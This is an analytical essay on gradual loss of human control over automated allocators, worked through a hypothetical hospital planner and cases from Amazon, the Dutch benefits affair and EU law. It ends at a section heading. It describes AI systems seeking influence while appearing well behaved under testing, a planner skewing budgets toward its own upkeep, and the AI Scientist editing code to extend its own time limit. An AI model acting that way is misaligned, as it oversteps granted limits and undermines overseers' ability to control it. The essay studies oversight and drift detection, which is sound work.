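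Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give a formula from two economists, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, that shows how far AI could push other countries in the same direction. If α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how readily taxable work shrinks, the most a government can raise from taxes on work, as a share of the economy, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

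With ε at 0.5, this maximum is 46% when capital receives 40% of income, 18% when it receives 80%, and 5% when it receives 95%. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI, which could make up the shortfall. But a government that relied on this tax would still depend more on AI companies than on citizens.

The comparison with oil could overstate or understate the problem. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so a change in revenue doesn't necessarily undo institutions that already work. But oil states still need people to staff their offices and security forces, and AI could take over that work as well.

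### How stopping becomes too expensive

The same process could happen much faster within one organisation. Suppose that when the planner is introduced, the hospital authority has forty bed managers who can plan by hand. The authority stops training new ones, and each year a fifth of the rest leave or lose the skill. Going back to manual planning would lower the official measure by one point for each missing manager, because treatment would be delayed while a replacement learned the job. The planner scores about 100 points a year.

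The board should go back only if manual planning would gain more than the switch costs. If it looks four years ahead, it will tolerate a planner that falls short of the old team each year by up to a quarter of that cost:

| Years since training stopped | Managers who can still plan by hand | Cost of going back, in points | Yearly shortfall the board will tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
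| 2 | 26 | 14 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 13 | 27 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 4 | 36 | 8.9 |

After ten years, the board would still be right, on its own figures, to keep the planner even if it did nearly 9 points a year worse than the old team would have done. If the board looked only one year ahead, it would tolerate a shortfall of 36 points. In the earlier calculation, the planner had a reason to protect itself because it had a long horizon, but here the board's short horizon protects it even if it doesn't look ahead at all.

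Other alternatives to the planner may disappear as wards redesign their forms to suit it and rival suppliers stop bidding. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, observes that such lock-in often results less from technical merit than from sunk costs, routine and chance. For example, the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard.

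*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar decline in government. Visible emergencies draw analysts away from long-term prevention until rebuilding the lost expertise is no longer worthwhile. In Sahoo's simulation, expertise falls to that point in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. The simulation uses assumed equations rather than data from any real government, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict its speed.

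People can delegate work without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The hospital board never loses its right to decide. It can also still replace the planner with people, but doing so gets harder every year.

### Getting what you measure

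In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people might gradually lose control. In the first, AI makes goals that people can measure much easier to achieve, while other goals fall behind. For example, a system can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because the result is soon clear, but it can't learn that way how to help the person work out which candidate would be better for society.

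Police forces might reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and companies might raise their profits by manipulating customers. People would correct such problems for a while by improving how they measured success, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. They might never all agree that things had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer for some time.

A hospital planning system could fail like this even if it had no interest in its own survival. If clerks record a wait as over when a nurse first telephones the patient, the system may move nurses from the wards to the telephones. Recorded waits would fall while patients waited longer for treatment.

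The other failure Christiano describes involves patterns of behaviour that spread because they gain influence. A system that sought influence would score well in training, because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour might favour the systems that were best at appearing well behaved. People could lose control suddenly, and be unable to regain it, if many automated systems broke down together during a war or a disaster.

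This scenario starts like the earlier example of hospital planners that survived budget rounds because they spent heavily on data, but it ends with systems that pursue influence deliberately. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. In a comment on the essay, he said he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* objects to reading Kulveit and colleagues' argument as a retelling of Christiano's. The two arguments differ mainly in what they assume about alignment, meaning how well AI systems do what people want. Christiano describes what might happen if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that success would not be enough, because every system could follow its instructions while the institutions that use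 these systems stopped serving people.

### What bureaucracies can teach about software

Human organisations can also grow beyond their usefulness. In 1971 the economist William Niskanen set out the best-known theory of how this happens. As Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, Niskanen assumed that officials want large budgets because money makes them important. In his theory, only the agency knows what its work costs, so it proposes the largest programme that the legislature would still consider worth its cost and exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

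Suppose 200 safety inspections are worth $100 million to the legislature and cost $50 million, while 300 are worth $120 million and cost $115 million. The legislature would do best to buy 200. But if the agency claims that 200 would cost $99 million, buying them seems to gain only $1 million, while buying 300 gains $5 million. So the legislature buys 300, and the agency's budget is more than twice what it should be.

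The theory has had limited success in describing real officials. *Bureaucracy and Public Economics* notes that Niskanen's early work offered no evidence about how agencies behave and assumed a passive legislature that did not carefully compare alternatives. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) reported the first direct tests and found no support for either set of predictions it examined. Miller and Moe describe the most common criticism, that officials may want other things, such as spare resources, as well as or instead of a large budget.

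The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials would rather do interesting work in a small agency close to power than run a large one with many staff and problems. They may therefore hand routine work to other bodies, even if their budgets shrink. In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002), Julie Dolan found that senior US federal officials tended to want less public spending than the general public, even in their own departments' areas. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), the evidence is mixed, and Niskanen himself later allowed that officials might care about income and perks, or about the work itself.

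Most of these objections concern what officials want, so they don't settle anything about software, which has no salary or career. The theory's point about the gap in information does carry over. A board that relies on its planner to forecast how well a cheaper planner would perform is in the position of Niskanen's legislature. The forecast could mislead the board without any intent to deceive, because the planner may lack data on cheaper versions, just as it does on rivals.

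The people around the planner do have ordinary motives. Its supplier earns more from a larger contract, and the department that runs it may gain staff and importance. Niskanen's theory may fit them better than it fits the planner.

Software is easier to check than an agency in one respect. The board could run a copy of the planner on last year's records with half the sensors removed and compare the plans, while a legislature can't run the same agency twice with different budgets. But software is also harder to restrain, because an official may dislike managing a large department or care about the public, and a planner that follows a single formula has no such preferences.

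Fear of criticism may explain more about the board. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes the economist Clare Leaver's hypothesis that officials who worry about their careers may distort decisions to avoid visible criticism. If the board stops the planner and waits lengthen, people will know to blame the board, but critics will struggle to find a decision to object to if it keeps a planner that is slowly getting worse.

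### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička mainly criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but leaving out feedback that would slow it down. In his view, people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and resist. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. The United States, the European Union and China would also respond differently from one another, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely. Jedlička also suggests that people's expectations of very advanced AI could change how it develops before it arrives.

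This is a fair objection to any forecast of smooth change, though Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived and that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

The objection is weaker inside a hospital. The Luddites could see which machines were taking their work, but bed managers who move to the wards still have jobs, and patients can't see who planned the rota. People may have nothing to protest about until the planner fails, and by then few will know how to replace it.

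*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different objection, that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. Carl Shulman had argued similarly, in a comment on Christiano's essay, that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to improve alignment and largely reverse harms such as feeds designed to maximise clicks.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if wages disappeared, owners of capital would still receive income, and the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The essay therefore considers extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, about ten times as likely as all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned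 AI could be good, since people are often selfish or incompetent.

I find this persuasive about the fate of humanity as a whole, but nurses, patients and most of the board could still lose their influence over the hospitals, even if the planner's owner kept control of it. The planner might also run the hospitals better than they did, which would make the loss harder to notice and give them less reason to reverse it.

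### The cost of going first

Noticing a problem doesn't help much if anyone who tries to fix it alone is put at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI usually mean giving up something valuable, which tempts people to evade them, and that countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. This pressure could begin before AI is autonomous, because Sharma and colleagues, whose chatbot study came up earlier, expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants.

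To test this reply, imagine several private hospital groups that all use planners. Keeping a trained manual team costs each group $3 million a year. Without one, planner failures cost an average of $5 million a year. A group that drops its team while the others keep theirs can charge less and gain $3 million from new contracts, while a group that keeps its team alone loses $3 million. The yearly cost to one group is then:

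| | Other groups keep their teams | Other groups drop their teams |
|---|---|---|
| **This group keeps its team** | $3 million | $6 million |
| **This group drops its team** | $2 million | $5 million |

Each group saves $1 million by dropping its team, whatever the others do. If they all drop their teams, each pays $5 million instead of $3 million. Under these conditions the reply is right, and even a group that saw the danger would have no reason to act alone.

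However, the reply depends on competition. A public authority that runs all the hospitals in its region has no contracts to lose, so with the same costs it should keep its team. A rule that binds every group at once also solves the problem. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike ended with such a rule, a contract that limited the use of AI at all the major studios. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that when only a few competitors deal with each other repeatedly, they may be able to cooperate without a rule.

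Delay makes such an agreement harder. If the hospital groups agree while they still have their teams, each is immediately $2 million a year better off than if they all dropped them. If they wait until the teams are gone, each group must spend $20 million to rebuild, and the agreement takes ten years to pay for itself. This is the main weakness of planning to respond to problems as they emerge, because the cheapest time to act is before anyone has seen a failure.

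### Losing control of a planner with no motive

An organisation can become dependent on any planning system, even one that follows a fixed formula and never learns. This includes allocators like Borg, although theories about self-interested machines have little relevance to them.

Changing suppliers might not restore control, because only four managers can still plan by hand and the authority would need the new planner as much as the old one. A test for resistance to shutdown would also miss this dependence, since the planner could stop when the board told it to and still leave the wards without a plan for the next morning.

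Dependence makes a planner's excessive spending on itself harder to stop, whatever started it. If no new managers were trained for ten years, the planner could then waste nearly 9 points a year on its own servers before the board would gain anything by going back to manual planning. Dependence doesn't explain why the planner would overspend in the first place. That requires a skewed record, a careless renewal process or a system that reasons about its own future.

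## Does human review keep an automated allocator under control?

Organisations usually guard against a wasteful planner by giving someone the power to refuse its plans. Amazon has twice given staff this power over an automated allocator and then tried to get them to use it less.

### Overrides at Amazon

In the 2010s, under an initiative called "hands off the wheel", Amazon moved demand forecasting, stock ordering and price negotiation from its retail staff to software. Employees described the change in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*. At first, managers could easily override the software's decisions. If a brand told Amazon about a coming advertising campaign, for example, the manager could order more stock than the software had forecast. As the forecasts improved, Amazon discouraged overrides. Managers had to justify each one, and the push to automate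 made them reluctant to try.

Many on Amazon's retail team agreed with the policy. Elaine Kwon, who managed suppliers there from 2014 to 2016, called the software "a better model", and workers were glad to hand over tedious spreadsheets. But the team also lost interesting work, and some former members took their knowledge of the business to the brands they had once bought from.

The second case is software that tells Amazon warehouse managers where to put their workers. Business Insider reported on it in July 2026, drawing on internal Amazon documents and messages. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) describes one such tool, Full Facility Load Balancing, which rechecks staffing every few minutes and recommends moving people from overstaffed areas to busier ones. According to projections in Amazon's documents, the tool could save nearly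 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year.

Managers kept overriding the allocator. Some said it overreacted to brief lulls and recommended cuts that made no sense on the warehouse floor, or that it took people away from urgent work. One asked whether it knew that a tall, heavy man was far better at a certain job than a small 67-year-old colleague. Amazon's planners concluded that advice alone would not change what managers did, and one document called hard enforcement "the end goal for 2026."

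*亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), is the fullest retelling. It reports that when Amazon first tested enforcement, a warehouse manager asked for it to be turned off at once, promising to explain later, and a product manager suspended it within minutes. Amazon still aimed for fewer manual staffing changes in 2026 and planned to limit how far a manager could depart from the recommendation.

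Amazon disputes the report's premise. It says it is testing the tools at a small number of US sites, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations come from an early planning document. The messages came from a channel that only a few managers used, so they can't show how common the complaints were.

Amazon kept the override in both cases, but made it harder for the buyers to use and planned to do the same to the warehouse managers. The buyers' formal authority hardly changed, but their effective oversight shrank as overriding became more awkward.

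### The case for fewer overrides

Amazon had reasons to distrust its managers' judgement, because human allocators can be self-serving too. Some managers wanted to keep extra workers in their own areas to protect their productivity figures, and the documents describe managers who edited time records to hide hours.

Well-meant overrides can also reduce profits. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, merchants' overrides of a data-driven decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77% on average (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*). However, overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, where past data were a poor guide and the merchants knew things that the software did not.

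*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. As AI improves, a routine human check is therefore more likely to lower the average quality of decisions.

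Amazon also argues in its documents that if managers keep changing the plan, nobody learns how well it would have worked. That is true, but always enforcing the plan prevents the company from learning how well the managers' overrides would have worked. Amazon could measure both by enforcing the plan on randomly chosen shifts and allowing overrides on the rest.

Averages can also mislead, because overrides that do harm in a typical month may still be worth having. Suppose the hospital authority's bed managers make 100 overrides a month. Ninety of them each delay one extra patient, while the other ten correct real mistakes and each save six patients from a delay. The net result is 30 more delayed patients a month, or 360 a year. Suppose also that for one week a year a data feed fails, the planner sends staff to the wrong hospitals, and overrides save 500 patients from a delay. That outweighs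 the 360 extra delays, so the board would be wrong to ban overrides on the basis of ordinary months alone.

The board may also be judging overrides by figures that the planner has influenced. Suppose a manager cancels some of the planner's sensors and hires a nurse instead. The ward treats more patients on time, but its records are now less complete and show fewer. This good override looks like a mistake in the authority's figures, so a board that removes overrides for performing badly may remove the ones that would have corrected the planner's bias towards its own upkeep.

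### How often reviewers catch mistakes

A reviewer can correct a planner only if she notices its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of the error or assume the system knows better than they do.

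Researchers have found this bias in several professions, to varying degrees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys some of the older evidence. In a 1999 study of simulated flight, people cross-checked their instruments less when they had an automated aid. Dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool at first but later returned towards their old habits. Deference to software is therefore not inevitable, and judges ignoring a tool is a different problem from doctors trusting one too much.

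Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for those who received correct advice, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment.

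The trial shows how much bad advice can hurt a trained reviewer's performance, but it was small. The comparison group also had good advice rather than none, so the trial doesn't establish whether the doctors would have done better alone.

The effort needed to disagree also affects how well people review. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Some had to correct any error they flagged, while others only had to flag it. Those who had to make corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. Amazon's rule that managers must justify each override also makes disagreeing take more effort, so it discourages good overrides along with bad ones.

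Researchers measure the bias in different ways. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures it by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. Frequent agreement could mean that participants deferred blindly or that the recommendations were good. A hospital authority that monitored only how often its managers approved plans would face the same ambiguity. Planting deliberate errors, as Qazi and colleagues did, removes this ambiguity.

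### Deference outside the laboratory

Experiments usually last an hour or so and involve a task that the researchers chose. Sharma and colleagues, whose study of chatbot conversations came up earlier, looked at what people do with an AI system of their own accord. Their sample came from one week in December 2025. They counted several kinds of conversation:

| What happened in the conversation | Share of conversations |
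|---|---|
| The AI could have seriously distorted the user's picture of reality | 0.076% |
| There were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| There were signs that the user had acted against their own values on the AI's advice | 0.018% |

The second row includes milder cases as well as severe ones, so it isn't a subset of the first. The bottom row amounts to about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations. Sharma and colleagues regard the figures for actual harm as a lower bound, since people who regret following advice rarely return to tell the chatbot.

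Some people in these conversations treated the AI as an authority and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others sent messages the AI had written without changing a word, then came back for the next one. The risk of harm generally rose as users deferred to the AI or depended on it more. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to mislead users or take over their decisions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

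A hospital authority can't use these rates to predict how often its managers will approve a bad rota, because managers see the planner's output every day, whether or not they ask for it. The study is more useful for showing where deference does harm. A manager who lets the planner decide which patients should wait longest is handing over a value judgement as well as a calculation.

### Why careful reviewers can still miss drift

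A planner can become harder to review as it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a bed manager spends two minutes checking each decision and notices every mistake. If the planner is wrong once in 100 decisions, she finds a mistake about every three hours and twenty minutes. If it improves to one mistake in 1,000, she finds one about every 33 hours. She does the same work, but spends most of a working week without finding anything to show that her checks matter. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent.

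Drift is a separate problem that attention alone can't solve. A manager could correctly approve each of 120 monthly increases that together triple the planner's share of the budget, because nobody asks her about the total.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some let officials depart from a recommendation, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green argued that the evidence doesn't support the policies' assumption that people can do the oversight expected of them. He also warned that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, since an agency can point to the official who checks each result.

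His alternative would move the burden from the official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. This would have helped in cases where the tool should never have been used. It would help less with a planner whose behavior drifts after it passes the review, unless the agency has to repeat the process.

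### What Dutch benefits officials could not see

The Dutch childcare benefits affair was a clear failure of human review. The tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and could reclaim it later. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand.

Amnesty International described this system in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The official reviewing an application knew that the model had picked it out but was not told why its score was high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. An official who didn't know this could not discount the score for it or tell a superior that the model was singling out foreigners.

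The review therefore appeared to check the model but did almost nothing to correct it. The official could decide whether the papers were in order, but not whether this family deserved more scrutiny than its neighbours. Training a model on such reviews can also reinforce its original bias, through the same feedback loop as in predictive policing.

After a review, the authority often reclaimed a whole year's benefit because parents could not prove they had paid their own small share of the cost, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

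Some people inside the authority knew that something was wrong. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted improperly towards a large group of parents and should compensate them. She knew what the reviewing officials did not, but she had no power to stop the recoveries, and her superiors did not follow her advice. Parliament learned of the memo only in 2020.

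The software was only part of the cause. The harsh recoveries came from the authority's strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019, and staff also ran fraud investigations without the model. The model also had no stake in the outcome. Human review can fail even when an allocator does nothing to evade it, if the organisation has set up the review so that it can't find the fault.

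### What European law requires

Two European laws require human review, and each covers only some of what a planner does. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, summarises Article 22 as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract.

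The word "alone" might let an organisation escape the ban by having someone approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22 that would make it easier to automate decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop those changes.

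The article protects only individuals. A patient whose operation the hospital planner cancels might be able to invoke it, but a ward that loses a nurse to data collection could not, nor could a region whose planner slowly takes a larger share of the budget.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design each high-risk system so that people can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

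These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that this law came into force on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

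The Act might only partly cover the hospital planner. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assigning tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, deciding who is eligible for essential public services, and sorting emergency patients. Dividing a budget between nurses and servers is not clearly on the list. Even where Article 14 applies, it sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require anyone to keep doing the work by hand.

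### Too few people to review everything

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let AI agents do the work and report back. He would give them "minimal privileges, minimal role" and have the department monitor its networks and tools continuously. At the same event, however, an official from US Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop.

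Rojas's alternative is better than review by a tired official who approves everything. A planner that lacks permission to move technicians away from a rival's trial can't do so, however inattentive its reviewer is. But someone still has to choose the permissions and read the reports, and the cuts that removed the reviewers may remove those people too.

Officials elsewhere have noticed the same gap. In September 2026 a working group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Governing with agentic AI*. The group's members, writing in a personal capacity, agreed that agents could bring real value to public services but that their capabilities were developing faster than the safeguards they needed. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* explains why adding a reviewer worked better with older systems. Those systems flagged a case or ranked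 some options, and an official then made a visible decision. An agent that continuously weighs several goals and acts on the result leaves no single moment for the official to step in.

Most organisations have so far required human approval only for the most serious actions. The OECD interviewed 25 organisations for *Agentic AI in organisations*. According to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none of them gave agents unrestricted autonomy, and they commonly required human approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments or deleting data. The sample is small and probably cautious, since only 25 of the 74 invited organisations agreed to talk.

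Requiring human review only for irreversible actions is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, and it works well against sudden disasters. It is a poor defence against drift, which consists of small actions that anyone could undo. For example, a planner could assign one fewer technician to a rival's trial each month without ever triggering a review.

### Giving reviewers enough time

ProPublica reported in 2023 that software at the health insurer Cigna flagged claims for refusal and company doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Over two months the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine care. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could not have judged each case independently.

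Suppose the hospital planner makes 1,200 decisions a week that need approval. At two minutes each, checking them takes 40 hours, which is a full-time job for one manager. At fifteen minutes each, it takes 300 hours, which would require between seven and eight managers. If the authority can't afford that, it could have one manager spend fifteen minutes on each of the 60 most important decisions, which would take 15 hours, and approve the rest without review.

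The remaining 25 hours could go to questions that don't come up in any single decision. The authority's software now compares each budget line with the month before, so it never flags the planner's upkeep. It could instead compare upkeep with the last share the board expressly approved, and ask for a new decision whenever the share had grown by a tenth. Growth of 1% a month would then reach the board in the tenth month, and over ten years the board would have to decide roughly twelve times whether it wanted a more expensive planner. This rule needs only a spreadsheet, though statistical audits can look for subtler patterns.

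### Letting people disagree without a penalty

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisation first and screen design second. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, and doing so must not damage their careers, even when their employer judges them by how many cases they complete. Amazon's buyers knew they could override the system, but apparently doing so could still damage their careers.

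The main drawback of this freedom is that people will make more bad overrides, like those that reduced the car-parts retailer's profits. An authority can limit the harm without discouraging disagreement in particular. It could ask managers to explain a random sample of their approvals as well as their overrides, so that agreeing isn't always the easier choice. It could also allow overrides freely where local knowledge matters most, such as in a new clinic with little data, and restrict them more in settled routines.

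Reviewers also need authority that matches their responsibility. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, and they warn that users can become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they had no means to prevent. They recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Their study closely describes one kind of workplace but doesn't measure how much each condition helps.

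### A second source of information

The Dutch officials had time and legal authority, but they knew about the risk only from the model. A hospital manager is in a similar position if the planner supplies the plan, the forecast behind it and the records of how the last plan worked.

One inexpensive remedy is to have people form a view before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar methods with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think*. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. An organisation that chooses software by how much its staff like it may therefore choose a design that does less to stop them from following wrong advice.

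The records need protection as well. The authority could employ a few clerks whom the planner can't reassign and have them check the waiting times of 200 randomly chosen patients a month. At ten minutes a patient, that would take about 33 hours a month. If the clerks' figures differ from the planner's, the board should not use the planner's figures to judge either the plans or the overrides.

Reviewers also need to know how a system reached its result. Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, a research agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI. During tests in 2024, some of its experiments ran over their time limit, and the agent tried to extend the limit by editing the code instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished results could have missed that the agent had tried to give itself more time than its users allowed.

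The authority can then measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs validation like any other part of the process. For example, the authority could slip 20 flawed plans a month into the queue and, if a manager approved one, withdraw it before it took effect. If managers caught only eight, the board would know that human review misses most errors of that kind. But planted errors tend to be larger than the individual steps of a gradual drift, so a good score would not prove that reviewers can detect drift.

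### People who can still do the work

A reviewer's independent judgement depends on skills that she may lose by relying on the system. The best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find these growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it.

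The researchers did not assign the examinations at random, so other changes, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only a few months on either side of the change.

According to Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Their example is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation, and is just as able to go where she wants. The hospital authority's managers, however, need to be able to plan by hand because they use that skill to recognise a bad plan. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) likewise argues that pathologists should keep their expertise in examining tissue even as AI takes over more of the caseload.

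Evidence from aviation suggests that thinking skills need more practice than manual ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. A bed manager's job consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking, so the skill may fade faster than a physical one would.

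### Rehearsing the switch to manual planning

Keeping skilled people on the payroll is expensive. In the earlier example, a manual team cost each private hospital group $3 million a year. A public authority could spend less by keeping a smaller team that practises regularly, provided the rest of the staff also know what to do when the planner stops.

Suppose the managers practise by planning the whole region by hand one day a month, and the hospitals do 10% worse on those days than they would with the planner. The hospitals score 100 points a year with the planner, or about 0.27 a day, so twelve practice days would lose them about a third of a point a year, or 3.3 points over ten years. In the earlier example, an authority that let its skills decline for ten years would have to give up 36 points to return to manual planning. Even if the practice days went five times as badly, the ten-year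 loss would be less than half of those 36 points.

The calculation assumes that one day a month is enough to preserve the skill, which nobody has tested for planners of this kind. It also leaves out the patients who wait longer on practice days and may reasonably object. The authority could begin with one hospital on a quiet day and keep the planner running in the background so that it could take over if the managers fell behind.

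The board would also learn from practice days how hard it would be to switch the planner off. Without them, it has only an estimate, which may come from the planner. If a practice day goes badly, the board learns, while it still has managers who can train others, that it is losing its alternative to the planner.

The planner must not control the managers' practice time, because it could shorten this week's waits by sending the managers to the wards instead. The board would have to fix those hours in advance, as the law fixes minimum staffing, and exclude them from what the planner can allocate.

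## How could the drift be detected?

A planner can drift for years without producing a plan that managers who practise planning by hand would recognise as bad. Suppose a clerk has a spare hour. She could update the records that the hospital authority's planner learns from or help patients at reception, and both would do about the same good, so a manager has no reason to object to either choice. Suppose also that an impartial method would choose the records in 50% of such cases and the planner chooses them in 51%. In 100 cases, the impartial method would choose the records about 50 times, give or take five, so a manager who examined that many decisions could not distinguish one extra from chance. The authority can only find the tilt by examining many more decisions together.

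### Counting everything that supports the planner

The planner's maintenance contract is easy to find in the accounts, but other support for it is harder to see. The clerks who record waiting times may be on the wards' payroll, the sensors may come out of the buildings budget, and the hours that technicians spend cleaning data may go unrecorded. This support could grow while the planner's own budget stayed flat. A full account also covers spending on alternatives to the planner, such as the rival's trial and the bed managers' practice days, because cutting that spending can protect the planner better than a new server would.

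The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning signs that people are losing control of an AI system. One is that the system acquires more resources than it is authorised to have. The hospital planner would never trigger that warning, because the authority has authorised it to spend the money. Another sign on the list, gradual drift in behaviour, fits this case better, but someone has to measure it.

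That measurement needs a fixed starting point, such as upkeep's original 2% share of the budget, rather than last month's figure. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), which tests ways of detecting gradual change, likewise compares a system's errors with a baseline from before the change began. The authority should also adjust for workload, using a formula set in advance, because a planner that takes on two more hospitals needs more servers.

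### How a cumulative-sum test works

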